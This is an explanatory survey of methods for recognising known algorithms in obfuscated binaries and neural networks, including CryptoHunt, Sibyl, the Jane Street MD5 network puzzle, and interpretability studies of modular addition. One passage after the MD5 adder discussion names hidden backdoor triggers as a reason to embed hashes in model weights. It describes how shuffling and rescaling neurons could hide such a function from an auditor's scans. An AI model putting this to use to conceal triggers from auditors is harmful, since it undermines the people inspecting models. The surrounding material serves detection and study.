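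In 2017, Xu and Ming, in *Cryptographic Function Detection in Obfuscated Binaries via Bit-precise Symbolic Loop Mapping*, presented CryptoHunt, which addresses this problem by comparing loops bit by bit. It also starts from a trace and looks for loops, but it accepts loops whose rounds take different branches, as in RSA. It then treats every input bit of the loop body as an unknown and works out a Boolean formula for every output bit. For example, if a loop adds the two-bit numbers x₁x₀ and y₁y₀, the last two bits of the sum are

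s₀ = x₀ ⊕ y₀

s₁ = x₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ (x₀ ∧ y₀)

where ∧ means "and", and the bracket is the carry. Code that adds the numbers in some roundabout way must still give logically equivalent formulas. Packing the numbers into one word only changes where each bit is stored.

Before CryptoHunt can compare these formulas with those of a reference implementation, it has to find out which bits correspond. Suppose the formulas are a ∨ (b ∧ c) and q ∨ (p ∧ r), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". When only one input is 1, the first formula is true only if that input is a, and the second only if it is q, so a must correspond to q. This leaves two of the six possible pairings. CryptoHunt repeats such tests, discards more pairings with random inputs, and gives the remaining ones to a theorem prover, which checks whether the formulas agree on every input. The tests reduced the number of queries to the prover by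 about 95%.

Xu and Ming tested CryptoHunt on 25 open-source projects, five each for TEA, AES, RC4, MD5 and RSA. They compiled the cryptographic code without obfuscation, with obfuscated control flow, and with obfuscated control flow and data. CryptoHunt found the algorithm in every version, while Aligot found none once the data was obfuscated. Aligot also missed an unobfuscated AES from the library Libgcrypt, because the reference came from OpenSSL and the inner loops of the two libraries have different inputs and outputs.

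The 2⁻¹²⁸ calculation doesn't apply to CryptoHunt, which matches the formula for one loop body, because unrelated programs can contain the same short loop. For this reason, Xu and Ming used RC4's key preparation as a reference instead of its final XOR. They found no false positives in a small sample of ten ordinary programs, including compression tools, even after inserting constants such as TEA's.

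CryptoHunt can also recognise some modified ciphers. Xu and Ming recovered a version of XTEA from malware that attacks Apache web servers, and reported that its author had reduced the number of rounds and changed the constant to 0x61C88647. They may have misread the second change, because adding this number is the same as subtracting the standard constant. The recovered code also starts its running sum at 0xCC623AF3, which is 11 times the standard constant in 32-bit arithmetic, the normal starting value for 11 rounds. The program that Xu and Ming wrote for their test did use the new constant in a non-standard way, so the test was still fair. CryptoHunt recognised the cipher because its reference formula covers a single round and leaves the running sum as an unknown. Aligot failed because the outputs differed from those of standard XTEA.

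### Sibyl: testing functions one at a time

Aligot and CryptoHunt work with whatever inputs the program happens to use. An analyst can instead choose the inputs and run a single function in an emulator, a simulated processor where every value can be recorded. *Sibyl* (Mougey, 2017) presents a tool that does this, mainly for standard library functions.

To test whether a function is strlen, which returns the length of a text, Sibyl puts "Hello %sworld!" into the simulated memory, passes its address to the function and checks whether the result is 14. It then tries a second text to rule out a function that always returns 14. If the function crashes or runs for too long, Sibyl moves on to the next test. The tests also check what the function wrote to memory, since many functions return nothing useful.

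The choice of inputs matters because these outputs are less distinctive than those of ciphers. In Mougey's example, a function that returns 4 for the inputs 2 and 2 could be addition, multiplication or exponentiation. The inputs 2 and 3 would distinguish them, giving 5, 6 and 8 respectively. Mougey points out that, in general, ruling out false positives requires trying every possible input.

Sibyl is much faster than the tools that analyse traces. According to Mougey's documentation, it applied 26 tests to 3,085 functions of the program BusyBox in 36 seconds and named 21 of them. On builds of BusyBox for two other types of processor, it named 48 and 16. The builds may differ, but the wide range also suggests that Sibyl missed some functions, made false matches or both.

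Sibyl doesn't need the program to call the function, but it needs information about where the function starts and how it receives its arguments. It can also generate new tests from a recorded run. Mougey used this to create a test for part of the hash function SHA-1, although someone still had to supply the argument types.

### What these methods miss

Aligot and CryptoHunt can identify only code that runs while they are recording. If malware encrypts files only after a certain date or on a command from its operator, the cipher won't run during an ordinary recording. Some malware also detects Pin and quits. Hassanin's *CipherTrace* emulates a whole computer and keeps the recording tool outside it, but malware may still detect the emulation.

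Modified ciphers are another problem, as Russian-TEA showed. An analyst who anticipates a modification can allow for it. Calvet and colleagues made TEA's constant an extra input to their reference implementation, so that Aligot recognised versions with other constants. CryptoHunt tolerates changes to the values that its formula leaves open, but different brackets would change the formula itself.

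The candidate algorithm must also be in the tool's library. Bin Junaid observed in August 2026 that earlier tools for recognising ciphers in binaries, including those that use emulation, had no references for the new post-quantum standards. The Windows version of the Kyber ransomware family already protects its file key with ML-KEM, one of these standards, while a related version is presented as using ML-KEM but uses RSA.

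Some tools don't need a library but give a less specific result. Hassanin's tool identifies the type of cipher, such as a block cipher with a fixed substitution table. K-Hunt (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) finds the key without identifying the cipher. It looks for arithmetic-heavy code that runs more often when the input is longer and handles random-looking data. The key is usually the shorter of the two inputs to that code. K-Hunt found insecurely handled keys in 22 of 25 programs, and it also works on proprietary ciphers.

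The fixed library is less of a limit now that language models can write a reference implementation themselves. Chen and colleagues checked the models' Python versions of each program's encryption against the correct output on five hidden inputs. In one case, GPT-5.4 identified a possible mistake in how its code for the cipher Threefish prepared the key. In a basic setup, it compared only the outputs, which differed, and never found the error. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it also printed intermediate values, compared them with the decompiled code and corrected its version until it matched the binary.

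The models of early 2026 were worse at watching the original program run. Across 9,605 attempts, the average score was 33 out of 100 when the model never used a debugger and 13 when it used one eight times or more. Chen and colleagues don't think the debugger caused the failures. In successful attempts, the models used it to check a specific guess, while in failing ones they kept setting breakpoints and rerunning the program without one.

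## A neural network that computes MD5

Comparing outputs with a reference implementation has also identified an algorithm inside a neural network. In early 2025 Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network and all its weights as a puzzle and asked readers to work out what the network did. Jane Street suggested starting with the last two layers and gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0. The network returned 0 for almost every other input too. The firm had built it by hand to calculate the MD5 hash of the input and compare that hash with a stored one.

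Accounts differ on the date. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent analysis of the file, gives February 2026. But PromptLayer's catalogue entry *2025-03-10* (2025) shows that the model's files are in a repository named after a date about a year earlier. The earlier date fits the firm's own account.

The network has 55 inputs, one for each character, and 2,721 layers of weights with ReLUs between them. All the weights are whole numbers. Training almost never produces such weights, so solvers could see at once that someone had designed the network.

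### How MD5 works

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) defines a procedure that turns a message of any length into a 128-bit hash. The procedure first pads the message with a single 1 bit, then zeros, then the message's length as a 64-bit number, so that the total is a multiple of 64 bytes. The padding takes at least nine bytes, so the longest message that fits in one 64-byte block is 55 characters, which is why the network has 55 inputs.

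MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, A, B, C and D, which start from the four constants given earlier. It changes one of them in each of 64 steps, which form four rounds of 16. The first step is

new A = B + ((A + F(B, C, D) + X + T₁) <<< 7)

where X is one of the sixteen 32-bit words in the block, T₁ is the first sine constant, and <<< 7 rotates the bits seven places to the left. All additions discard multiples of 2³². The function F works on each bit position separately, taking the bit from C if the bit in B is 1 and from D if it is 0. Later steps swap the roles of the four numbers and change the message word, the constant and the rotation, and each round has its own version of F. After step 64, MD5 adds the four starting values to the results and outputs all four numbers.

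For "vegetable dog", the first word contains the letters "vege", which make 0x65676576 with the lowest byte first. The step then goes as follows:

F(B, C, D) = 0x98BADCFE

A + F(B, C, D) = 0xFFFFFFFF

adding T₁ = 0xD76AA478 gives 0xD76AA477

adding X gives 0x3CD209ED

rotating by 7 gives 0x6904F69E

adding B gives 0x58D2A227

A step of MD5 is easy to undo with the message word it uses, but someone who has only the hash doesn't know that word. Each word also affects four steps, one in each round. Rivest conjectured that finding a message with a given hash would take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

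### The equality test in the last two layers

Jane Street's account follows one solver, a university student named Alex, who began with the last two layers as the puzzle suggested. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. The groups have the same weights, but their biases (the constants that neurons add) differ by 1 from one group to the next. The final neuron gives the groups weights of 1, −2 and 1.

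Alex worked out that these layers test whether sixteen bytes equal sixteen stored ones. For a calculated byte v and a stored byte x, the network computes

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

The first stored byte is 199, so its three neurons have the biases −200, −199 and −198.

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
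| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 230 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 30 − 62 + 32 = 0 |

When v is below 199, all three neurons are off. When it is above 199, each neuron is either on or at zero, and the weights make their outputs cancel. The test is exact only for whole numbers; for example, a v of 199.5 would give 0.5.

The final neuron adds the sixteen results and a bias of −15. If m bytes match, its output is ReLU(m − 15), which is 1 when all sixteen match and 0 otherwise. This is also why the usual method of adjusting an input step by step to raise the output fails. Unless at least fifteen bytes already match, a small change in the input leaves the output at exactly 0, which gives no clue about which changes would help.

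Anyone can read the stored hash from the biases. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives its sixteen bytes as C7 EF 65 23 3C 40 AA 32 C2 B9 AC E3 75 95 FA 7C. At this point, Alex knew only that the other 2,719 layers had to produce these bytes from some input.

### Treating the network as equations

He first tried to trace small parts of the network by hand, as an analyst might read disassembled code, and gave up after some hours. He then tried to find the input with a solver.

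Integer programming finds whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. A ReLU isn't linear, but an extra variable can describe it. For y = ReLU(z), let n be 1 if z is negative and 0 otherwise, and let M be larger than any value that can occur. A standard formulation uses four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mn, y ≤ M(1 − n)

When n = 0, they force y to equal z, and when n = 1, they force y to be 0. Alex converted the whole network into a program of this kind and ran a solver on it, but the solver never finished.

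He then simplified the network, much as Where's Crypto? normalises a data-flow graph. Each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so a message word that MD5 uses in a late step has to be copied through every layer on the way. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value, and Alex merged each of them with its source. He also removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number and combined neurons that had identical inputs. These and similar simplifications reduced the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

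Next he worked out the smallest and largest value each neuron could have, layer by layer. For example, if the inputs to the counting network from the first section are between 0 and 1, then h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is between 0 and 2, and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is between 0 and 1. Many neurons in the puzzle could only be 0 or 1. A rewriting rule would need such ranges to treat the two XOR networks as equivalent.

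Because the ranges were small, Alex could switch to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. He used one variable for each possible value of each neuron, about 200,000 in all. After a day, the solver had reduced them to 20,000, but then it stalled.

Without knowing it, Alex was asking the solver to break MD5. *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (Zaikin, 2022) used SAT solvers to find inputs for a version of MD5 with only 28 of its 64 steps, and described inverting the full function as still unrealistic. CryptoHunt also passes formulas to a solver, but to check whether two short formulas are equivalent, which is much easier than finding an input that produces a given hash.

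### From repeating layers to MD5

Alex then reasoned that since a person had designed the network to have a solution, yet search had failed, it might contain a function that is deliberately hard to reverse, such as a hash function. He also noticed that the layer widths repeated exactly, in what Jane Street describes as 32 periods of length 48. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all do.

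The answer pointed him in the right direction, but MD5 has 64 steps, not 32. The period length is also hard to match to the file, because 32 periods of 48 layers would cover only 1,536 of its 2,721 layers. The 48 was probably 84 with the digits reversed. Then 32 periods would cover 2,688 layers, or 42 for each of MD5's 64 steps, and a pattern that repeats every 42 layers also repeats every 84. Another solver counted 64 sections of 84 layers, which is the same total if each ReLU counts as a separate layer. The remaining 33 layers are about what the network needs to encode the length, add the starting values and test for equality.

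Repetition helped Alex for the same reason that Aligot looks for loops. A network without loops has to contain every repetition in full, like a loop that a compiler has unrolled.

The stored value was 128 bits long, which ruled out hash functions with longer outputs but not MD4, MD5's predecessor. To identify the function, Alex typed in some text, calculated several common hashes of it with ordinary programs, and compared them with the values reaching the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. Sibyl also identifies functions by running them on chosen inputs. The method was easier to use here than in malware because the network's input and the sixteen bytes before the test were visible.

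An unrelated function would match all 128 bits by chance with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, as calculated in the previous section. The match therefore left no real doubt that the network computed MD5 on the inputs that Alex tried. Alex recognised that it didn't prove the same for every input. hxp, a team that organises hacking contests, once exploited this limitation with a program whose MD5 looked normal to anyone who sampled it in a debugger. If the input passed a hidden check, the program switched to a version with 12 steps, which a solver can easily invert.

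### Finding MD5's variables in the activations

The puzzle's network also computed incorrect MD5 hashes for long messages, and Alex hoped that this error would let him reverse the function. To find the cause, he had to know which neurons held which of MD5's variables.

He asked Gemini, Google's language model, to write an ordinary MD5 program. His code recorded the sequence of values that a variable took as this program ran, then searched the activations in each of the network's 32 blocks for the corresponding value. For "vegetable dog", the first value to look for would be the 0x58D2A227 calculated above, which in binary is

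0101 1000 1101 0010 1010 0010 0010 0111

A run of 32 neurons with these activations, in this order or reversed, probably holds the new A. If the network has about 2 million neurons, each block has roughly 60,000, so random bits would produce this pattern somewhere in a block about once in 70,000 attempts. Finding the right values in successive blocks makes coincidence far less likely. Alex found that some groups of neurons exactly matched MD5's variables, while others held intermediate results.

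A malware analyst does something similar by running a program in an emulator and comparing its memory with the variables in a reference implementation. Olah expected dividing memory into variables to be the hardest part of understanding a network. Alex spent days trying to find readable parts without MD5's description and failed, but could then take the variables from the description.

With the neurons labelled, he followed a long message through the blocks to the first point where the network's values differed from the reference. The cause was in the first seven layers, which calculate the message's length in bits and should store it as four bytes. One byte can hold at most 255, so a message of 32 characters, which has 256 bits, already needs a second byte. For a length of 384 bits, the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead of the correct bytes, 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384).

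Later layers converted the impossible byte 384 into eight "bits", starting from the lowest:

130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

Subtracting 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 in turn and leaving the remainder in the last place would give these numbers. They still add up to the right total (130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384), but the network's logic can't handle the 130 because it works only on zeros and ones.

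Shamir describes the same limitation in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on building ciphers out of ReLUs. His XOR is the distance network from the first section, which is correct for bits and computes "something weird otherwise". Given 130 and 1, it returns 129. In the paper of the same name behind the talk, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used inputs other than 0 and 1 to attack AES networks built this way, and recovered the secret key every time. They also developed a construction that resists such attacks.

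The bug Alex found was less useful. The input's length is in the fifteenth word of the block, which MD5 reads only in steps 15, 26, 36 and 51, so he could write a modified MD5 that made the same errors as the network. Calvet and colleagues had done much the same when they added Russian-TEA to Aligot's library. But the modified MD5 looked as hard to reverse as the original. When Alex sent his findings to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

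Alex solved the puzzle by guessing. The designers had left hints that the input was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already hashed pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, and a larger list gave the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of an essay on AI research by Rich Sutton. The search was practical because he knew the function was MD5 and could run an ordinary program instead of the 2,721-layer network.

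### Whether a scan for constants would have worked

A malware analyst would probably have started by scanning the file for MD5's constants. Jane Street's account doesn't mention anyone trying this, so the following analysis is untested.

An unmodified scanner would almost certainly have failed. It would search for the first sine constant as the bytes 78 A4 6A D7. The network handles 32-bit numbers as separate bits, so its designers would most naturally have stored the constant as 32 weights or biases, each 0 or 1. In the usual 32-bit format for network weights, each takes four bytes, and a 1 appears as 00 00 80 3F. The constant would then take up 128 bytes of the file, which would not contain the sequence the scanner searches for.

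An adapted scan could read each layer's biases as a row of bits and look for 32 in a row that spell a sine constant. Even if all the bits were random, 2 million neurons, two reading directions and 64 constants would give only about

(2,000,000 × 2 × 64) / 2³² ≈ 0.06

accidental matches in the whole network. A few constants in the right order would therefore be convincing. The solver who counted 64 sections did notice constants entering each section and rotation amounts that differed between them, which suggests that the constants were there to find.

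Some of the sine constants might still have been missing. The designers could have calculated A + F(B, C, D) + T₁ in advance, because all its terms are fixed, and stored the result, 0xD76AA477, instead of T₁ itself, 0xD76AA478. The next three steps also add a starting value to a sine constant, so those sums could have been calculated in advance too. The other sixty steps don't allow this, so a scan that tolerated a few missing constants would still work. The starting values alone would be weaker evidence, because MD4 and SHA-1 also use them.

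### Why the match was exact

The layers that compute MD5 are long because of its additions. A single neuron can add two numbers, but MD5 also rotates and combines individual bits, so the network needs the sum in binary. For one position, let t be the sum of the two bits and the carry from the position below. Two ReLUs are enough to calculate the new carry and the resulting bit:

carry = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2)

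bit = t − 2 × carry

If t = 3, the carry is 2 − 1 = 1 and the bit is 3 − 2 = 1. Doing this for 32 positions one after another would take many layers, so Jane Street built an adder that computes the carries in parallel, in about 20 layers. Every intermediate value in such a circuit is a whole number, so Alex could search for exact values and treat a single wrong bit as an error.

Training is unlikely to produce a network like this. Shamir reports that repeated attempts to train networks on pairs of AES inputs and outputs always failed. The networks could memorise the examples but couldn't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher leaves no simple patterns to learn. MD5 also scrambles its input to avoid such patterns, so an auditor who found it in a model's weights could assume that someone had put it there, by hand or with software that turns programs into weights. One possible motive is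 to create a hidden trigger of the kind described in the first section. Gerault and colleagues list secret backdoors among the reasons for building cryptography into a network.

Someone hiding a hash function could also disguise it by shuffling the neurons in each layer and rescaling their weights, which would leave the outputs unchanged but destroy the rows of bits that a constant scan needs. Alex's search for values could still work if it compared each neuron separately with each bit of MD5's variables, over many inputs, and ignored scale. Comparing 2 million neurons with the 2,048 bits that MD5's 64 steps produce would take about 4 billion comparisons. If the bits behaved randomly, 60 inputs would reduce the chance of any accidental match to about one in 280 million. Spreading every bit over several neurons would defeat this version of the search too.

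Networks that learned their task from examples pose a more basic difficulty, because they may not contain the expected variables. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network trained to add two 8-bit numbers. Its author expected to find logic gates and carries, as in a hand-built adder, but the network had weights such as 0.7304437, and its first layer combined all the bits of both numbers into smoothly varying sums.

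## Networks trained to add numbers

Networks that learn arithmetic from examples can also contain recognisable variables, although these may be sines and cosines instead of bits and carries. The best-studied case is modular addition, which adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work this way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

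In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

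The team discovered the algorithm rather than recognizing one they already knew. One member noticed unexpected periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda traced them to it. Now that the algorithm has a public description, others can search for it by name.

### Addition by rotation

For each number from 0 to 112, the network stores a list of 128 weights, called the number's embedding. After training, these lists contain the cosine and sine of the number at a few frequencies. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then becomes the pair

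cos(wa), sin(wa)

which is a point on a circle. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times and ends at the starting point, so adding angles automatically discards multiples of 113.

The network has only the sines and cosines, not the angles themselves. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

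The attention heads and neurons calculate these products together. A head can multiply because it scales the information it copies by a proportion that also depends on the input.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, which the network can store as weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

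Take a = 50 and b = 80. Their sum is 130, so the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. For k = 14, the embeddings give

cos(50w) = 0.341, sin(50w) = 0.940

cos(80w) = 0.849, sin(80w) = −0.528

and the first two identities give

cos(130w) = 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.79

sin(130w) = 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 = 0.62

The cosine and sine of 17w have the same values, so 17 scores 1. But 25 scores 0.998, because moving eight places from 17 turns the angle by 14 × 8/113 = 0.99 of a full circle. The network distinguishes 17 from 25 by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

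| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, both at 2.59. The table gives all frequencies equal weight, but the trained network gives some more weight than others. With fitted weights, the formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

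### The spectrum as a signature

A scan for constants, like the one for MD5, would not find this algorithm, because different networks use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how training selects these frequencies in a simpler network without attention. It proves that each neuron starts with several frequencies, and that the one that is initially strongest and best aligned grows fastest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

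An analyst can instead look for the shape of the spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency occurs in the embeddings. Let Eₜ be one of the 128 embedding weights for the number t. For each k from 1 to 56, the analyst calculates two sums over all t from 0 to 112:

Cₖ = Σ Eₜ cos(2πkt/113)

Sₖ = Σ Eₜ sin(2πkt/113)

Frequencies above 56 repeat the lower ones. The strength of frequency k is the square root of the sum of Cₖ² + Sₖ² over all 128 weights. If a weight followed cos(2π × 14t/113) exactly, its C₁₄ would be 56.5 and its other C and S values would be 0.

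Before training, the embeddings are random, so the spectrum is almost flat. For independent random weights of equal spread, the strengths of the 56 frequencies would typically differ from their average by about 4%. In the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies that stood out and almost nothing at the other fifty. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six.

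Shuffling or rotating the 128 dimensions of the embedding would make a search for exact weights fail, but it doesn't change the spectrum. Renumbering the inputs at random would destroy the spectrum, so the analyst has to know which embedding belongs to which number.

The contrast between strong and weak frequencies develops late in training. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient rose sharply between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes through the data, although the algorithm had been forming since pass 1,400. Scanning a half-trained network for dominant frequencies could therefore miss an algorithm that has already partly formed.

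Operations other than addition can need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular addition often have a few dominant frequencies. For modular multiplication, a better sign was a bias in the weights towards either cosines or sines.

A sparse spectrum shows that the network stores waves, but not that it uses them to add. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it does with ablations, which remove part of a network's computation. They tracked the effect on the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%, so everything else in the scores had been slightly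 counterproductive.

They also found that the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores respond almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing these directions from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

One more check shows the trigonometric identity itself. In the direction that belongs to cos(14 × 2πc/113), the activations closely followed

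44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires two coefficients with equal magnitudes and opposite signs, and in the network the magnitudes differ by only about 2%. This is much more specific evidence than the spectrum, but it requires running the network on all the inputs.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that added modulo 59. They named Nanda's algorithm "Clock" and found another algorithm that starts from the same kind of circles. They called the second one "Pizza" because it uses points inside the circle as well as on its edge.

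Pizza averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. The average of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle depends on half of their sum, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, as in the distance network from the first section. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons that together closely approximated the doubled-angle wave.

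The resulting score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. With k = 14, the factor is 0.63 for 50 and 80. It is only 0.014 for 50 and 54, because the two points lie on almost opposite sides of the circle and their average is close to the centre. Pizza therefore depends more on having several frequencies than Clock does. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network.

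The two algorithms are hard to tell apart using the embedding spectrum because both place the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues introduced two other measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so both changes have the same effect and the measure is close to 100%. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the network multiplies them.

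Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that pairs with the same difference get nearly the same score, which suggests Pizza.

| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
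|---|---|---|
| How closely the embeddings form circles | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention always copies from both inputs in equal proportions, so its attention heads can't multiply. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between constant and standard attention. Those with mostly constant attention learned Pizza and those with mostly standard attention learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks still learned Pizza at higher levels of standard attention. After several tries with a very wide network, they found Pizza under fully standard attention, so an analyst can't safely infer the algorithm from the architecture alone.

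A scan that looks for clean circles in the embeddings would miss many networks that add perfectly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' definition. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study. The definition is strict because it requires each of the four main directions in the embeddings to follow a single wave, so a network that mixed two waves in one direction would fail it but could still have a sparse spectrum.

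### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and other variants all carry out a single, more general algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number in that range.

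The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 113 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues replace the exact sets with approximate ones. In the example above, frequency 14 gave nearly the same score to 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. A neuron that uses this frequency can't distinguish these numbers well, but other frequencies separate them, and only 17 scores highly at every frequency.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy did not fall in a large share of the training settings they tried. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide 66 exactly, which is where the ordinary theorem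 would apply.

A signature for the abstract algorithm would resemble the class signatures in Where's Crypto?, which identify a cipher as a Feistel cipher without determining which one. It would match more networks, but each match would give the analyst less information. For instance, a match wouldn't show whether the network has Pizza's weakness on inputs from opposite sides of the circle.

McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all the available frequencies instead of a sparse set. Networks with another layer or trainable embeddings learn only a few, and the researchers don't know why.

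The networks trained by He and colleagues are of the first kind, and suggest a different signature for that kind. Their main example adds modulo 23 with 512 neurons. The neurons together use all 11 possible frequencies, but each uses only one. A neuron's input weights follow cos(wt + φ), where φ is a shift called the phase, and its output weights follow a cosine with twice that phase.

Trigonometry explains the doubling. Before the activation function, the neuron receives

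cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

If the neuron squares this value, as in He and colleagues' theoretical version, the result contains the term

2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

Squaring doubles both the angle and the phase, so the output weights need the phase 2φ to favour c = a + b. It also produces unwanted terms, but these cancel when summed across neurons with the same frequency, because the phases of those neurons are evenly spread. An analyst could check from the weights alone that each neuron has a single frequency and that its output phase is double its input phase.

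In the most direct follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock doesn't occur naturally. The values entering the first layer of neurons should lie on a circle in Clock, at an angle that depends only on a + b, and fill a disc in Pizza. The researchers downloaded one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published and found discs in both. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With both constant and standard attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of Pizza.

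Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two earlier measures using every combination of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 combinations. Neither measure always distinguished networks with standard attention from those with constant attention.

The results weaken the case for two separate algorithms, but they don't show that the two designs compute the sum in the same way. In the researchers' statistical tests, gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the two designs. The researchers also found that standard attention lets some neurons respond directly to the sum, as Clock requires. Many of these networks may therefore be mixtures of the two algorithms, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues had raised.

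### Language models

Ordinary addition has no modulus, so a language model can't rely on circles alone. A wave with period 10 can show that a sum ends in 8, but it can't distinguish 98, 108 and 118.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They then calculated how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer and took the spectrum of those increases. The strongest short periods were around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

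For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, one layer of neurons favoured all even numbers, and other layers favoured numbers with the right last digit. Waves with long periods favoured numbers near 108. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to pick out 108.

The researchers then filtered waves out of parts of the model. Removing long-period waves from the attention layers didn't affect accuracy, and neither did removing short-period waves from the layers of neurons. They concluded that attention mainly works out remainders, such as whether the answer is even, while the neurons mainly estimate the answer's size.

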